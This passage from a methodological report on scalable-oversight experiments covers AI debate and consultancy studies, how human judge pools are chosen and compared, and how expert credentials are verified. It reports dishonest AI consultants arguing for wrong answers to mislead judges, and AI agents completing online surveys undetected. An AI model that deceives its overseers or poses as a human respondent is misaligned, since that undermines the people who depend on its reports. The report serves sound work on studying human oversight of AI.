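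The researchers shortlisted 158 people whose answers were clear and consistent, while keeping a demographic balance. They then cut the list to 68 based on how long people had taken and how thorough their answers were. Half of the 68 held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The survey cost $1,973, or about $29 per judge.

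Judges marked claims as true or false before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The models could cite real web sources, including unreliable ones. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
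| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's summary reports an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, meaning how much higher their final accuracy was with debate than with consultancy. Both groups gained about seven points in debate, so the difference between them comes entirely from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

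Dishonest consultants misled mainstream judges more often than they misled sceptics. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges changed their minds in 46 of 76 sessions and sceptics in 25 of 64. Perhaps people who trust official sources are also more likely to trust a confident adviser who cites them. But the difference between the groups could be due to chance. A direct test of whether the advantage of debate depended on belief found no significant effect (*p* = 0.13).

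The groups were also less different than their recruitment suggests. Before any debate, sceptics were right on 62% of the claims and mainstream judges on 64%. People's general attitude to the pandemic does not determine their answer to a question such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Someone who distrusts all masks and someone who trusts them could both say yes. The study therefore shows that debate helps people with sceptical views, but it is weaker evidence that debate can overcome a strong false belief about a specific claim. Recruiting people based on their answers to the claims themselves would test that more directly.

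#### Different judges in the two formats

Differences in judges' selection and experience also make it harder to compare debate with consultancy. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then selected 51 of them for the debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore better on average, and they had already done six or seven consultancies each.

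Before the debates, the 51 judges were only 1.8 points more accurate than the 68 judges had been before the consultancies. This does little to show that the two groups were equally careful, because careful people would show their advantage mainly in how they handle arguments, not in what they already know.

The published averages do limit how much the selection can explain. Suppose that all 68 people judged the same number of consultancies. For selection to account for the entire ten-point lead, the chosen 51 must have scored 70.1% in consultancy as well. The average for all 68 was 60.0%, so the other 17 would have scored

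(68 × 60.0 − 51 × 70.1) ÷ 17 ≈ 30%

That is much worse than guessing, and hard to believe. If the 17 had guessed, the 51 would have scored about 63% in consultancy, and selection would explain three of the ten points. So debate probably did help, but by somewhat less than ten points.

The effect of practice is harder to rule out. All the judges did consultancy first, so the debate scores reflect anything they had already learned about questioning GPT-4o. The researchers could remove the selection problem by comparing the two formats among the 51 people who did both, but removing the effect of practice would require a new experiment in which half the judges start with debates.

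### One session per person

Carro and colleagues avoided both problems by having each person judge a single session. They recruited 507 people on Prolific for five conditions, including consultancy. Accuracy rose significantly in the main debate condition, from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), but changed little in consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Before anyone had read an argument, the debate group's accuracy was ten points lower than the consultancy group's. This gap could have arisen by chance. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and random assignment would produce a gap of ten points or more between groups of that size about one time in five. But the gap makes the comparison depend heavily on the measure used. Debate beats consultancy by 19 points on change in accuracy but by nine on final accuracy, and the 95% confidence interval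 for the nine-point lead runs from about −6 to 24 points.

A low starting point makes improvement easier. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to 50%, so guessing could in principle account for over half of the 16-point gain. The final score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than chance, since 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

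In two other conditions of the same study, people read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others, so up to that point they had done the same task as the main debate group. The group sizes in the table are again inferred from the percentages.

| Group | Judges | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
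| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The same procedure, with people from the same platform, produced gains of 16, 11 and 4 points. Together, the three groups went from 48% to 59%. That ten-point gain is a better estimate of how much debate helped these judges than the 16 points in the main comparison, and confusion cannot explain it, because the combined group started close to 50%. Comparisons between pools also need caution, because these three samples from one pool differed by as much as samples from different pools do in other studies.

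#### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also simulated majority votes by small groups of judges, using verdicts the judges had given individually. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the verdicts by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Live discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

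The improvement from voting is about what probability predicts. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time will reach a correct majority about 63% of the time. Voting strengthens the judges' existing tendency, so it helps only if they are right more often than not. It helped much more with the better judges of Khan and colleagues. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges per question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each of those judges had read a different debate on the question, so the vote also evened out the debaters' mistakes.

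The future overseer might be a panel. If so, a study of single judges would understate how well oversight works, and recruiting six decent judges for each question could be a better use of money than searching for one excellent judge.

### AI models as substitute judges

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, and many debate studies use a language model as the judge instead. Three of these experiments gave similar tasks to people and to models, so they can be used to test whether models are adequate substitutes for human judges.

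In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, neither the human judges nor the model judges could see the story. People scored 88% in debate and 78% in consultancy, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% and 54%. A study with only model judges would have correctly found debate better, but it would have put the advantage at 22 points instead of 10, because the model was much worse than people at resisting a dishonest consultant.

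The results were different for the COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates and people after 70.1%. Although their accuracy was nearly equal, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the person it was replacing in only 68% of cases, so the two were often wrong about different claims.

The researchers also tried to make the model more like the human judges by giving it personas with a judge's age, education, politics and beliefs about the pandemic. Its accuracy in debate rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The paper presents this as a sign that such models could make good overseers, and it may be. But the personas made the model a worse imitation of the human judges, because they raised its accuracy to seven or eight points above theirs.

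The personas also did not predict individual verdicts well. In debates, a persona agreed with its human counterpart 66% of the time. Two judges with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would agree about 61% of the time, because both are usually right. So the personal details improved the predictions at most a little. They helped more in consultancy, where agreement rose from 52% to 65%.

In the study by Carro and colleagues, replacing the human judges with a model could have reversed the result, depending on which model was used. Debate helped the human judges and raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. But it lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite significant.

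The researchers also tried instructing the models to hold a true or false belief about each topic. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy to 52%, close to the human level. But before the debate, the model was right 91% of the time when told to hold a true belief and 13% of the time when told to hold a false one. The debate lowered the 13% to 8%. The model may simply have been following instructions, in which case the experiment measured its obedience to a prompt rather than how firmly it held a belief.

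Copies of a model are also a poor substitute for a panel of people. Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant improvement, while voting among people added nearly 20 points. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly reduced the accuracy of seven identical ones.

Substituting models for human judges produced errors in different directions. Models did worse than people on hidden stories, about the same on COVID-19 claims and far better on obscure technology, at least before the debate. Researchers therefore cannot estimate how people would have done by applying a standard correction to a model's score. Models remain useful for testing questions and instructions before paying human judges, which is how Khan and colleagues used them.

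### Separating the pool from the rest of the design

These experiments are good evidence that scores depend on the individual judge, especially in consultancy, and that selecting or training judges raises scores. They provide no evidence that students, contractors or Prolific participants are inherently better judges. The university judges scored 84% in debate, and the Prolific judges in the most recent study scored about 59%, but their tasks were different. The university judges had stories with quotations as evidence, while the Prolific judges had unfamiliar technology about which many people started with false beliefs, and nobody knows how either group would have done on the other's task.

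Researchers could test how the choice of judges affects results without running new debates. Khan and colleagues showed that people judge fixed transcripts as accurately as live debates, so a researcher could give one set of transcripts, half debates and half consultancies, to people from two pools. The researcher would have to give both pools the same instructions, pay and practice, and assign people to formats at random. Any remaining difference in accuracy between the pools would then come from the people.

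The main obstacle to comparing pools of judges is sample size. If accuracy is around 80%, a researcher needs about 500 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between debate and consultancy in a single pool. Detecting that the advantage of debate is ten points larger in one pool than in another takes about 2,000. Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts in their main experiment, and Michael and colleagues collected 250 from their human debates and consultancies.

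## Choosing between crowd platforms, contractor pools and students

Pools differ in speed. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, collected 499 complete responses on Prolific in about two and a half hours. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, needed a 14-week semester to collect 555 usable responses from psychology students. If a study needs 500 independent verdicts, speed may decide the choice. But crowd platforms are a poor source of people who can argue well, and most of their users expect a short task. The choice of pool also determines how much researchers can learn about their participants and how familiar those participants are with the research.

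### How people join a crowd platform

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is an open marketplace where workers register themselves and Amazon does little screening. Prolific runs a closed pool. According to its *Methodological Justification Pack* (2026), Prolific invites 13% of the people on its waiting list, and 55% of those pass its entry checks, so about 7% of applicants get in. Applicants must show a government document and record a live video selfie, and Prolific later asks for new selfies without warning. CloudResearch, a competitor, has sold filtered access to MTurk's workers and also runs its own platform, Connect.

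Companies such as Qualtrics and Lucid sell access to *online panels*, which are groups of people who have agreed to receive surveys. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* that a panel service may combine several suppliers for one study and often limits studies to about 20 minutes. That is enough time for a single short debate, but not for the session that Recchia and colleagues ran on Prolific, whose tutorial, questions and final tests took over an hour.

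### Filtering people before the study

Prescreening filters limit who sees a study, using information the platform already holds. Prolific offers several hundred, including first language, industry of employment and field of study, and the last two could help keep lawyers out of a study of legal advice. But most of the answers are self-reported. Prolific verifies age and country of residence, and takes approval rates and past participation from its own records. Age and country are also the only questions participants must answer, so a filter on field of study can miss suitable people who left that question blank.

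Filters quickly shrink the pool of eligible participants. Prolific tells researchers to expect 40–50% of eligible people to respond, so a study that needs 400 participants should have 800 to 1,000 eligible people. With few exceptions, researchers have to screen through Prolific's own system and can't turn people away once they have started. If no filter fits, researchers can run a short paid survey and invite only the people who qualify to the main study, as the COVID-19 debate study did.

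Participants can't see which filters a study uses, so they have less reason to lie, but announcing the requirements removes that protection. Peer and colleagues told participants about a better-paid future study whose minimum age was several years above the age they had given earlier. About half of the participants on each platform claimed to qualify. An erratum to their paper, *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, later reported that a technical error affecting women had made some of the dishonesty results wrong, so the exact share is uncertain. The corrected analysis still found more dishonesty on MTurk than on Prolific or CloudResearch.

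### Why approval rates say little

In an example from CloudResearch's *Participant Approval Ratings*, a participant with five rejections in 500 projects has an approval rate of 99%. Many researchers treat a high rate as a sign of careful work, and Douglas and colleagues describe a minimum of 95% as standard practice in online social science.

Approval rates are a weak filter because researchers reject very few submissions. Prolific reports that researchers rejected 0.5% of all submissions in 2025, and attributes this to its own checks, which it says remove most problem participants before they reach a study. Cohen and colleagues argue that on MTurk, academics usually have to pay everyone who finishes, however bad the data, so accounts that submit bad data keep good records. If a participant is careless half the time and researchers reject one in ten of the careless submissions, that participant's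 approval rate is 95%, which is high enough for most studies.

Approval rates cluster near 100%. When Peer and colleagues recruited without any filter, the median self-reported approval rate was 98% for MTurk workers, for MTurk workers recruited through CloudResearch, and for Prolific participants. The three groups still differed widely in attention and comprehension, so approval rates could not have explained the difference.

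Oversight studies on Prolific have set different minimum approval rates for participants' past submissions. Carro and colleagues required 95%, Recchia and colleagues 97% and Liu and colleagues 100%. Nobody has tested whether stricter thresholds produce better judges, and the studies' tasks differ too much to tell by comparing their results. Despite requiring 100%, Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 submissions, about 8%, because participants failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast.

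Requiring a 100% approval rate can exclude an excellent judge over a single unfair rejection, and it favours people with short histories. If every submission had a 0.5% chance of rejection, 61% of people with 100 submissions would have a perfect record, but only 8% of people with 500. Real rejections probably cluster among careless participants, which would leave more people with clean records, but the bias against long histories would remain.

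The best evidence on how much approval-rate and experience thresholds improve data quality comes from MTurk. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who reads the questions should tend to agree with one statement in a pair and disagree with the other. Among 400 unfiltered MTurk workers, 48% tended to answer both statements the same way. Among 600 workers with approval rates above 95% and more than 500 completed tasks, 43% did. In samples of 100 each, the figure was 1% on Connect and zero on Prolific.

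An approval filter may still help a little. Peer and colleagues found a small positive relationship between approval rates and data quality in samples that already required a rate of at least 95%, and such a narrow range makes any relationship harder to detect. A threshold of 95% or 97% is a reasonable minimum, but it can't replace a well-run platform or checks within the study.

### Comparing the platforms

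Platforms change, so older rankings are partly out of date. Cohen and colleagues note that an early comparison found no difference in quality between Prolific and MTurk, while most later ones found a large gap. Peer and colleagues collected their data in September 2020 and March 2021. In the unfiltered round, 81% of Prolific participants correctly summarised the instructions for two tasks, compared with 42% on MTurk and about half on panels from Qualtrics and Dynata, another survey company.

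This comparison was not independent, since three of its five authors worked for Prolific. Prolific appeared to outperform CloudResearch in the first round, but that lead depended on CloudResearch's filter settings. Douglas and colleagues recount that CloudResearch objected to an early version of the comparison because the Prolific team had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters. In the second round, with the filters on, CloudResearch scored 5.78 out of 7 for overall quality and Prolific 5.87, a difference that could easily be chance. MTurk scored 4.55 despite a 95% approval filter.

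Douglas and colleagues, who had no funding from any of the platforms, gave an eight-minute survey to people from five sources. They required a 95% approval rate and at least 100 past surveys wherever the platform allowed it. To count as high quality, a respondent had to pass at least four of five attention checks, take long enough to read the questions and meet several other conditions. The researchers also showed respondents a 75-second video and later asked them to identify its topic.

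| Source | High-quality respondents | Recalled the video | Online surveys in the past year (median) | Cost per high-quality respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 26% | 52% | 130 | $4.36 |
| MTurk through CloudResearch's filters | 62% | 82% | 800 | $2.00 |
| Prolific | 68% | 83% | 170 | $1.90 |
| Qualtrics panel | 53% | 75% | 50 | $8.17 |
| Psychology students | 53% | 73% | 3 | $0 |

MTurk was the cheapest paid source per response but cost more than twice as much as Prolific per usable response. Only 26% of its responses were usable, partly because each respondent needed a unique location and only about half of MTurk workers had one. Students were exempt from this rule. MTurk still came last on the video question, which the location rule did not affect. Remembering a short video is closer to judging a debate than most attention checks are, though it takes much less thought.

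#### The ten-platform study

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, by Gordon and colleagues, is a larger and more recent comparison. The preregistered study covered 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from ten platforms of three types: direct panels, which recruit their own participants; marketplace aggregators, which pass on people from other companies' panels; and hybrids of the two. The researchers measured human data quality in seven ways and looked for *autonomous agent respondents*, AI systems that complete a study without a person answering.

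Direct panels gave better human data than hybrids on nearly every measure, and hybrids did better than marketplaces. Direct panels cost more per response but the least per response of acceptable quality. The differences between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of AI agents or of people using chatbots to improve their answers. The platform differences are therefore more useful to a researcher choosing a pool, though the agents got more attention.

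The tests flagged 11–16% of responses on MTurk as coming from agents, and 1% or less on every other platform. Most of the flagged responses were probably not from modern AI systems. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the flagged responses scored poorly on consistency and comprehension, whereas three chatbots that the team ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. This pattern fits older scripts that fill in forms with little regard for the questions.

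Prolific paid for this study and built its main detection tool. Two of the authors, including lead author Andrew Gordon, work for the company, and another used to advise it. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown that AI agents could complete surveys undetected, declined an invitation to join the project. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders could not verify the results because the company had not given them access to the tool. Preregistration limits how far a team can adjust its analysis afterwards, but it does not stop a sponsor from choosing the measures and settings in advance. Prolific also recruits its own participants, so it benefits commercially from the finding that direct panels are best.

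Independent work supports the case against unfiltered MTurk. Kay reached the same conclusion with data from 2024, and Cohen and colleagues describe another multi-platform comparison in which MTurk did badly on data quality and representativeness. There is at least one exception. According to Prolific, *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025) found that MTurk and Prolific both did better than Qualtrics and the mobile survey company Pollfish.

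The low counts of AI agents on platforms other than MTurk are less certain. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests on seven platforms, and between 6% and 41% of participants failed them, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Prolific's summary of a 2026 preprint by Kay and Vlasceanu gives rates of about 9% for Qualtrics, 5% for the panel company Forthright and almost none for Prolific or Connect. These estimates depend on the detection method, so 1% is not a safe assumption for any platform outside MTurk. Overall, the evidence favours platforms that vet their own pools, such as Prolific and Connect, for short oversight studies.

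*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, which covered 13,053 people, found that samples with demographic quotas were more representative, but their participants were often less attentive and honest. An experiment comparing debate with consultancy will usually benefit more from attentive judges than from representative ones. Quotas are more worth paying for in a study that aims to estimate how often the public would be fooled.

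These comparisons show where researchers are likely to find people who read the instructions. Participants need to do that to judge well, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. None of the comparisons had participants judge an argument between AI systems.

### Experienced and repeat participants

People on crowd platforms have often taken part in many studies, so they may recognise standard tasks, guess what the researchers expect or answer without much thought. In a debate experiment, someone who has done similar studies might already know that an adviser may be lying, and so be more suspicious than an ordinary chatbot user.

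The evidence that experience harms data quality is weak. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, CloudResearch's filtered MTurk workers had the most experience but still gave better data than the students, who had almost none. Peer and colleagues found that heavier users of MTurk gave better data, while heavier users of Prolific gave worse data in one round and showed no clear difference in the next. On MTurk, the worst data came from people who called it their main source of income but spent few hours on it.

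Prolific argues that experienced participants are often more careful. It cites a study in which Prolific participants who failed to solve a physics problem had spent four times as long on it as university students who also failed. That suggests persistence, but it is weak evidence about whether experienced participants behave naturally in a debate.

Researchers can cap how many studies a participant has previously completed, but this makes filtering by approval rate less reliable. A single rejection in ten submissions lowers a participant's approval rate to 90%, and ten approvals are little evidence of care. If previous exposure matters, asking participants whether they have judged AI debates before may be more useful than excluding everyone with a long history.

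Repeat participation in the same study is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues used only four detective stories, so anyone returning from a pilot might already know the culprit. Prolific lets researchers exclude people who took part in named earlier studies, but this doesn't work across platforms. In Peer and colleagues' second round, 23% of Prolific participants said they also used MTurk, and 32% of MTurk workers said they also used Prolific. The two platforms use different worker IDs, so researchers who recruit from both cannot easily spot the overlap. Keeping each set of questions on one platform avoids most of the problem.

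### Contractors who stay for weeks

For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues switched from the crowd platform Prolific to a pool of UK contractors on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, partly because they suspected that Prolific participants were making little effort. Candidates first completed a small version of the task, and a project manager or the lead researcher judged whether they had been prompt, committed and cooperative.

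The 106 freelancers in the main comparison each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read a model's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online and recorded their screens. Basic pay was $17.50 a question, or $840 in total. Of the 70 people planned for the first wave, 67 finished. Few people on a crowd platform would expect a job this long. The recordings also gave the researchers far more evidence of effort than completion times would have.

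The freelancers' extra commitment did not produce better oversight, since they scored about 74%, still slightly below the model. A contractor pool makes longer and more demanding protocols possible but does not ensure that they work.

#### Many verdicts from few people

A small group can produce an impressive number of verdicts. The freelancers gave 5,088 in all, compared with 768 in the Prolific experiment. But verdicts from the same person are not fully independent, because a good judge tends to be right repeatedly and a poor one wrong repeatedly. If each person gives *m* verdicts, and *r* is the correlation between two verdicts by the same person, then *N* verdicts are worth about as much as

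*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones for estimating average accuracy. With 48 verdicts per person and a correlation of 0.05, the 5,088 verdicts would be worth about 1,520. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about 490.

The loss was probably small in this experiment. The freelancers' individual scores had a standard deviation of four to six percentage points, no more than the six or so that chance alone would produce over 48 questions. The loss would be larger in consultancy, where Khan and colleagues found wide differences between judges. Having every judge work in both formats, with half starting in each, removes much of the problem because each person's skill then affects the scores for both formats.

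#### What a vendor does not show

Recchia and colleagues ran the trial task themselves, so they knew what candidates had done to get in. When a vendor supplies vetted workers, as Pareto did for Khan and colleagues, researchers may see only the people who passed. Unless the vendor reports how many people applied, what tests they took and how many failed, researchers can't tell what share of the population its workers represent.

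The platform comparisons show that clients of survey companies may learn little about the participants. Qualtrics did not tell Douglas and colleagues where it found its respondents. Neither Qualtrics nor Dynata told Peer and colleagues what participants earned, and Dynata asked them to leave out questions about how people used its site. The answers would have shown how many respondents took surveys for a living.

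A sample from an annotation company may also be biased in a way that clients can't see, because its workers may have spent months rating chatbot answers for AI developers. They would be good stand-ins for the people who supply training data today, but they might be much better than the public at spotting a model's errors. Some may also have judged earlier debates, as the five Pareto judges in the New York University code project had. Researchers should ask the vendor, and then the workers, about such work.

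Long contracts also make it harder to know who is doing the work. Recchia and colleagues allowed substitutions, and at least one freelancer passed the task to someone else. This may be acceptable when only the final answer matters, but in a study of how judges improve with practice, it would combine two people's learning into one record. Contractors also have a reason to please the researchers, who may hire them again, so the contract should make clear that their pay doesn't depend on which format performs best.

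### Students and staff

Researchers can train students and staff in person, watch them work and ask why they reached a verdict. Close supervision can produce good data. *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research* reports a memory experiment with undergraduates at the University of Geneva in which 87.6% of those tested in the laboratory met all of the researchers' quality criteria. According to Prolific's summary of the study, Prolific participants performed about as well as students tested online.

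Students working alone for course credit are less impressive. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, 18% of the students gave only partial responses, and those in the final sample did no better than the Qualtrics panel on overall quality. The paid student debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues were already interested in argument, so their results are better evidence about motivated debaters than about students in general.

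Students have the advantage of being new to research. Those surveyed by Douglas and colleagues reported taking a median of three online surveys in the past year, although Prolific argues that university participants often complete dozens of studies in a semester. Most of the surveyed students were about 18 and probably new to the university, so students recruited later in their degrees may have more experience.

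The main drawback of using students and staff is that they are close to the research. Team members know which result would count as a success, and a student may learn it from a supervisor or a friend. Members of a debating society may also believe that argument brings out the truth, and so try harder in debates than in consultancies. Researchers can't hide the condition, because judges can always see which format they are in. But they can keep the hypothesis from participants, ask them afterwards what they thought the study was testing, and check whether the result holds when team members' data are excluded.

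Good student participants are also scarce. A debating society might provide a dozen, and replacing those who leave takes time. Such a group suits early work, when the rules are still changing and a researcher wants to know why a judge made a mistake. A small group whose members know each other is a weak basis for a precise comparison of two formats, however talented they are.

### Three example studies

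The table is for experiments whose judges are meant to be non-experts. In the study of argument skill, the students are the debaters, and the judges come from elsewhere.

| Example study | Pool | Why it suits | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 15-minute session in which 400 people each judge one debate | A crowd platform that vets its own participants, such as Prolific or Connect | It can supply hundreds of independent judges quickly, and nobody carries practice from one format to another | Exclude people from pilots, and do not rely on approval rates to remove careless judges |
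| A month in which 30 people judge debates and consultancies every week | A contractor pool | Workers can stay, learn the task and spend time checking each answer | Run the trial task directly, forbid substitutes and have every judge work in both formats |
| A test of whether skilled debaters can make a false answer persuasive | Student debaters, with judges from a crowd platform | Students bring argument skill that is hard to find elsewhere, and researchers can coach them in person | Keep the research team out of both roles, and do not tell the judges which result the team expects |

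## Recruiting domain experts and checking their credentials

Domain experts do two jobs in oversight experiments. Some set the reference answers that researchers use to score everyone else, as fluent French speakers would in a sandwiching study of translation. Others serve as judges, when researchers want to know how well doctors or lawyers can oversee an AI system in their own field.

Setting reference answers and acting as a judge call for different people. Reference answers have to be right, so researchers should find the best experts they can and give them plenty of time, reference works and colleagues to consult. Judges have to resemble the doctors or lawyers who will do the overseeing, including the hurried and mediocre ones. Eminent professors could write an excellent answer key for a study of hospital doctors, but using them as judges would give misleading results. Nobody should do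 both jobs on the same questions, since their judgments would then be scored against their own answers.

Experts should also set the reference answers before they see any AI output. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. A researcher set the reference scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's commentary. The AI's scores differed from that reference by 0.55 points on average, but they differed by 0.85 from the average rating of experts who had not seen its output. The researcher's scores may have been better, but nobody can tell how much the AI influenced them, so Dong and colleagues treated the comparison with those experts as the main one.

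### When non-experts will not do

Most debate studies avoid the cost of experts by using questions with known answers, but this is impossible when the work has no answer key. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared models from OpenAI and other companies with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. People from the same occupation ranked the human and model work without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

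Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had the same problem in *TASTE*, which studied whether language models can tell good AI safety research proposals from weak ones. The only standard available was what experienced researchers preferred.

A capable model can't simply replace experts in setting a standard for judging responses. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compared how well AI judges spotted bad sources in model responses. It measured their agreement with experts using kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge built with expert guidance scored 0.79, while two coding agents that developed their own standards scored 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison was preliminary, but the unguided agents had clearly not worked out what the experts cared about.

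Non-experts may also be unable to do the task however hard they try. The best-known evidence comes from GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts got 34% right after spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People with a doctorate in the relevant field, or studying for one, got 65%. Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to about 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts.

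The experts were right only 74% of the time, even after discounting questions that they later recognised as flawed. One expert's answer is therefore not enough for an answer key on questions this hard.

The harder subset, GPQA Diamond, contains the 198 questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, which makes it useful for creating an expertise gap. But this selection guarantees the two experts a perfect score, and some of their right answers were probably lucky. New experts would almost certainly score below 100%, so a study that needs an expert ceiling on these questions has to measure it with new experts.

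### Defining the expertise

"Doctor" is too broad a category for most medical studies, because a surgeon with 30 years' experience may know little about adjusting drugs for heart failure. Doctors also differ in seniority. *ClinConsensus* (2026) used two groups of physicians to grade medical answers. In one group, 80 of the 90 physicians were residents, who are still in specialist training, while all 45 in the other were more senior.

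GDPval based its definition of an expert on the US government's official descriptions of occupations. Experts needed at least four years' experience in the relevant occupation and sector. A medical study could set narrower criteria, such as a current licence in cardiology and recent experience treating the condition being studied.

Some definitions of "expert" suit one part of a task better than another. The 12 experts in the teaching-video study needed only an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. That is reasonable for judging whether a video explains things clearly, but the ten qualities they rated also included factual accuracy. The videos covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and a good biology teacher may not notice a mistake about algorithms.

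Researchers can state the limits of their experts' knowledge. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) had three domain experts evaluate AI-written reviews of academic literature. It defines "domain expert" as someone with research experience in AI and in assessing such reviews, and states that the three did not have to verify every technical claim on every topic. Readers can then tell that the experts' approval applies more to how well a review is organised and supported than to its technical details.

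### Finding experts

The kind of expert researchers find tends to depend on where they recruit. Universities are convenient and make degrees easy to confirm, but they offer more academics than practitioners. Professional associations and personal networks can reach practitioners, although the researchers' own contacts may share their views. Freelance sites such as Upwork attract people with time to spare. Expert vendors recruit quickly, but researchers then depend on the vendor to check credentials.

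Crowd platforms can supply some kinds of experts. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), researchers recruited 50 paid participants through an online platform to compare reports of AI-run research. Participants needed a graduate degree, plus either verified expertise in computer science or a postgraduate specialisation in AI. Crowd platforms work best for recruiting people with common qualifications, since a platform may have thousands of computer scientists but very few heart surgeons.

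A young field has few experts to recruit. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, from MATS, a fellowship programme, and Constellation, an independent research centre. They acknowledge that ten people from two closely related institutions may share assumptions that the wider field does not.

Experts can also set a level of performance for models to beat. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models design AI experiments, recruited 24 people for this purpose. All had research experience directly related to their task and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The study paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reviewing the relevant literature beforehand, and banned AI help with designing experiments or interpreting the results. Each attempt cost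 $9,123 on average, mostly in salary.

At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the baseline score using less than half as much computing time. Choosing the best attempt makes that result more impressive, because the best of three equally qualified people will on average outperform about 75% of such people. The same choice would be wrong in a study of overseers, since an employer can't assume that its best expert will check every output.

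### Checking credentials, skill and conflicts

A credential check has to establish both that a qualification exists and that the applicant is the person who holds it. For a licensed profession, researchers can look up the applicant's name in the regulator's register and check that the licence is current and covers the right specialty. A university or a degree-verification service can confirm a doctorate. But an impostor who uses a real expert's name and record would pass all of these checks.

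The Markup (2026) describes such a case in ordinary recruitment. The recruiter took a screenshot of a candidate and showed it to a contact at a publication where the candidate had supposedly worked. The contact said this was "definitely not the same" person they had hired. Asking only whether someone of that name had worked there would not have revealed the deception. A better check is to compare the expert's face on a short video call with an identity document and a photograph from their employer or university.

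GDPval required applicants to have a strong CV showing promotion, professional recognition and management responsibility, and then to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks, and its experts had 14 years of experience on average. A model that matches these experts has matched a select group, and typical members of their professions might do worse.

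Researchers should also test candidates on a few problems from the study's subject for which they already have reliable answers. The problems should be new, because candidates can look up published ones. The pass mark should depend on how much it would harm the study to admit an unqualified candidate or reject a qualified one. If the experts will judge AI outputs, the test should include some incorrect outputs, because people who can solve a problem themselves may still accept a persuasive mistake.

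To identify conflicts of interest, researchers should ask candidates directly whether they have trained or rated the model under test, helped write the study's questions, or worked for a company that would benefit from a particular result. Confidentiality agreements may prevent candidates from naming a client, so asking a yes-or-no question about each developer may get more answers than asking for details.

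An expert who helped train a model might have taught it their own mistakes and would then approve those mistakes in its answers. They may also recognise the model's style. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the GDPval files, but graders could still have guessed where some work came from, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

*Deep Academic Survey* is a good example of what to disclose about evaluators' independence. None of its evaluators was an author, a member of the authors' laboratory or part of a collaborating team, and none had helped build the system or produce the texts under review. Conflicts of interest matter less when a computer does the scoring. The experts in TasteVal had worked for companies whose models they were competing against, but an automatic test scored everyone.

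### False credentials and poor work

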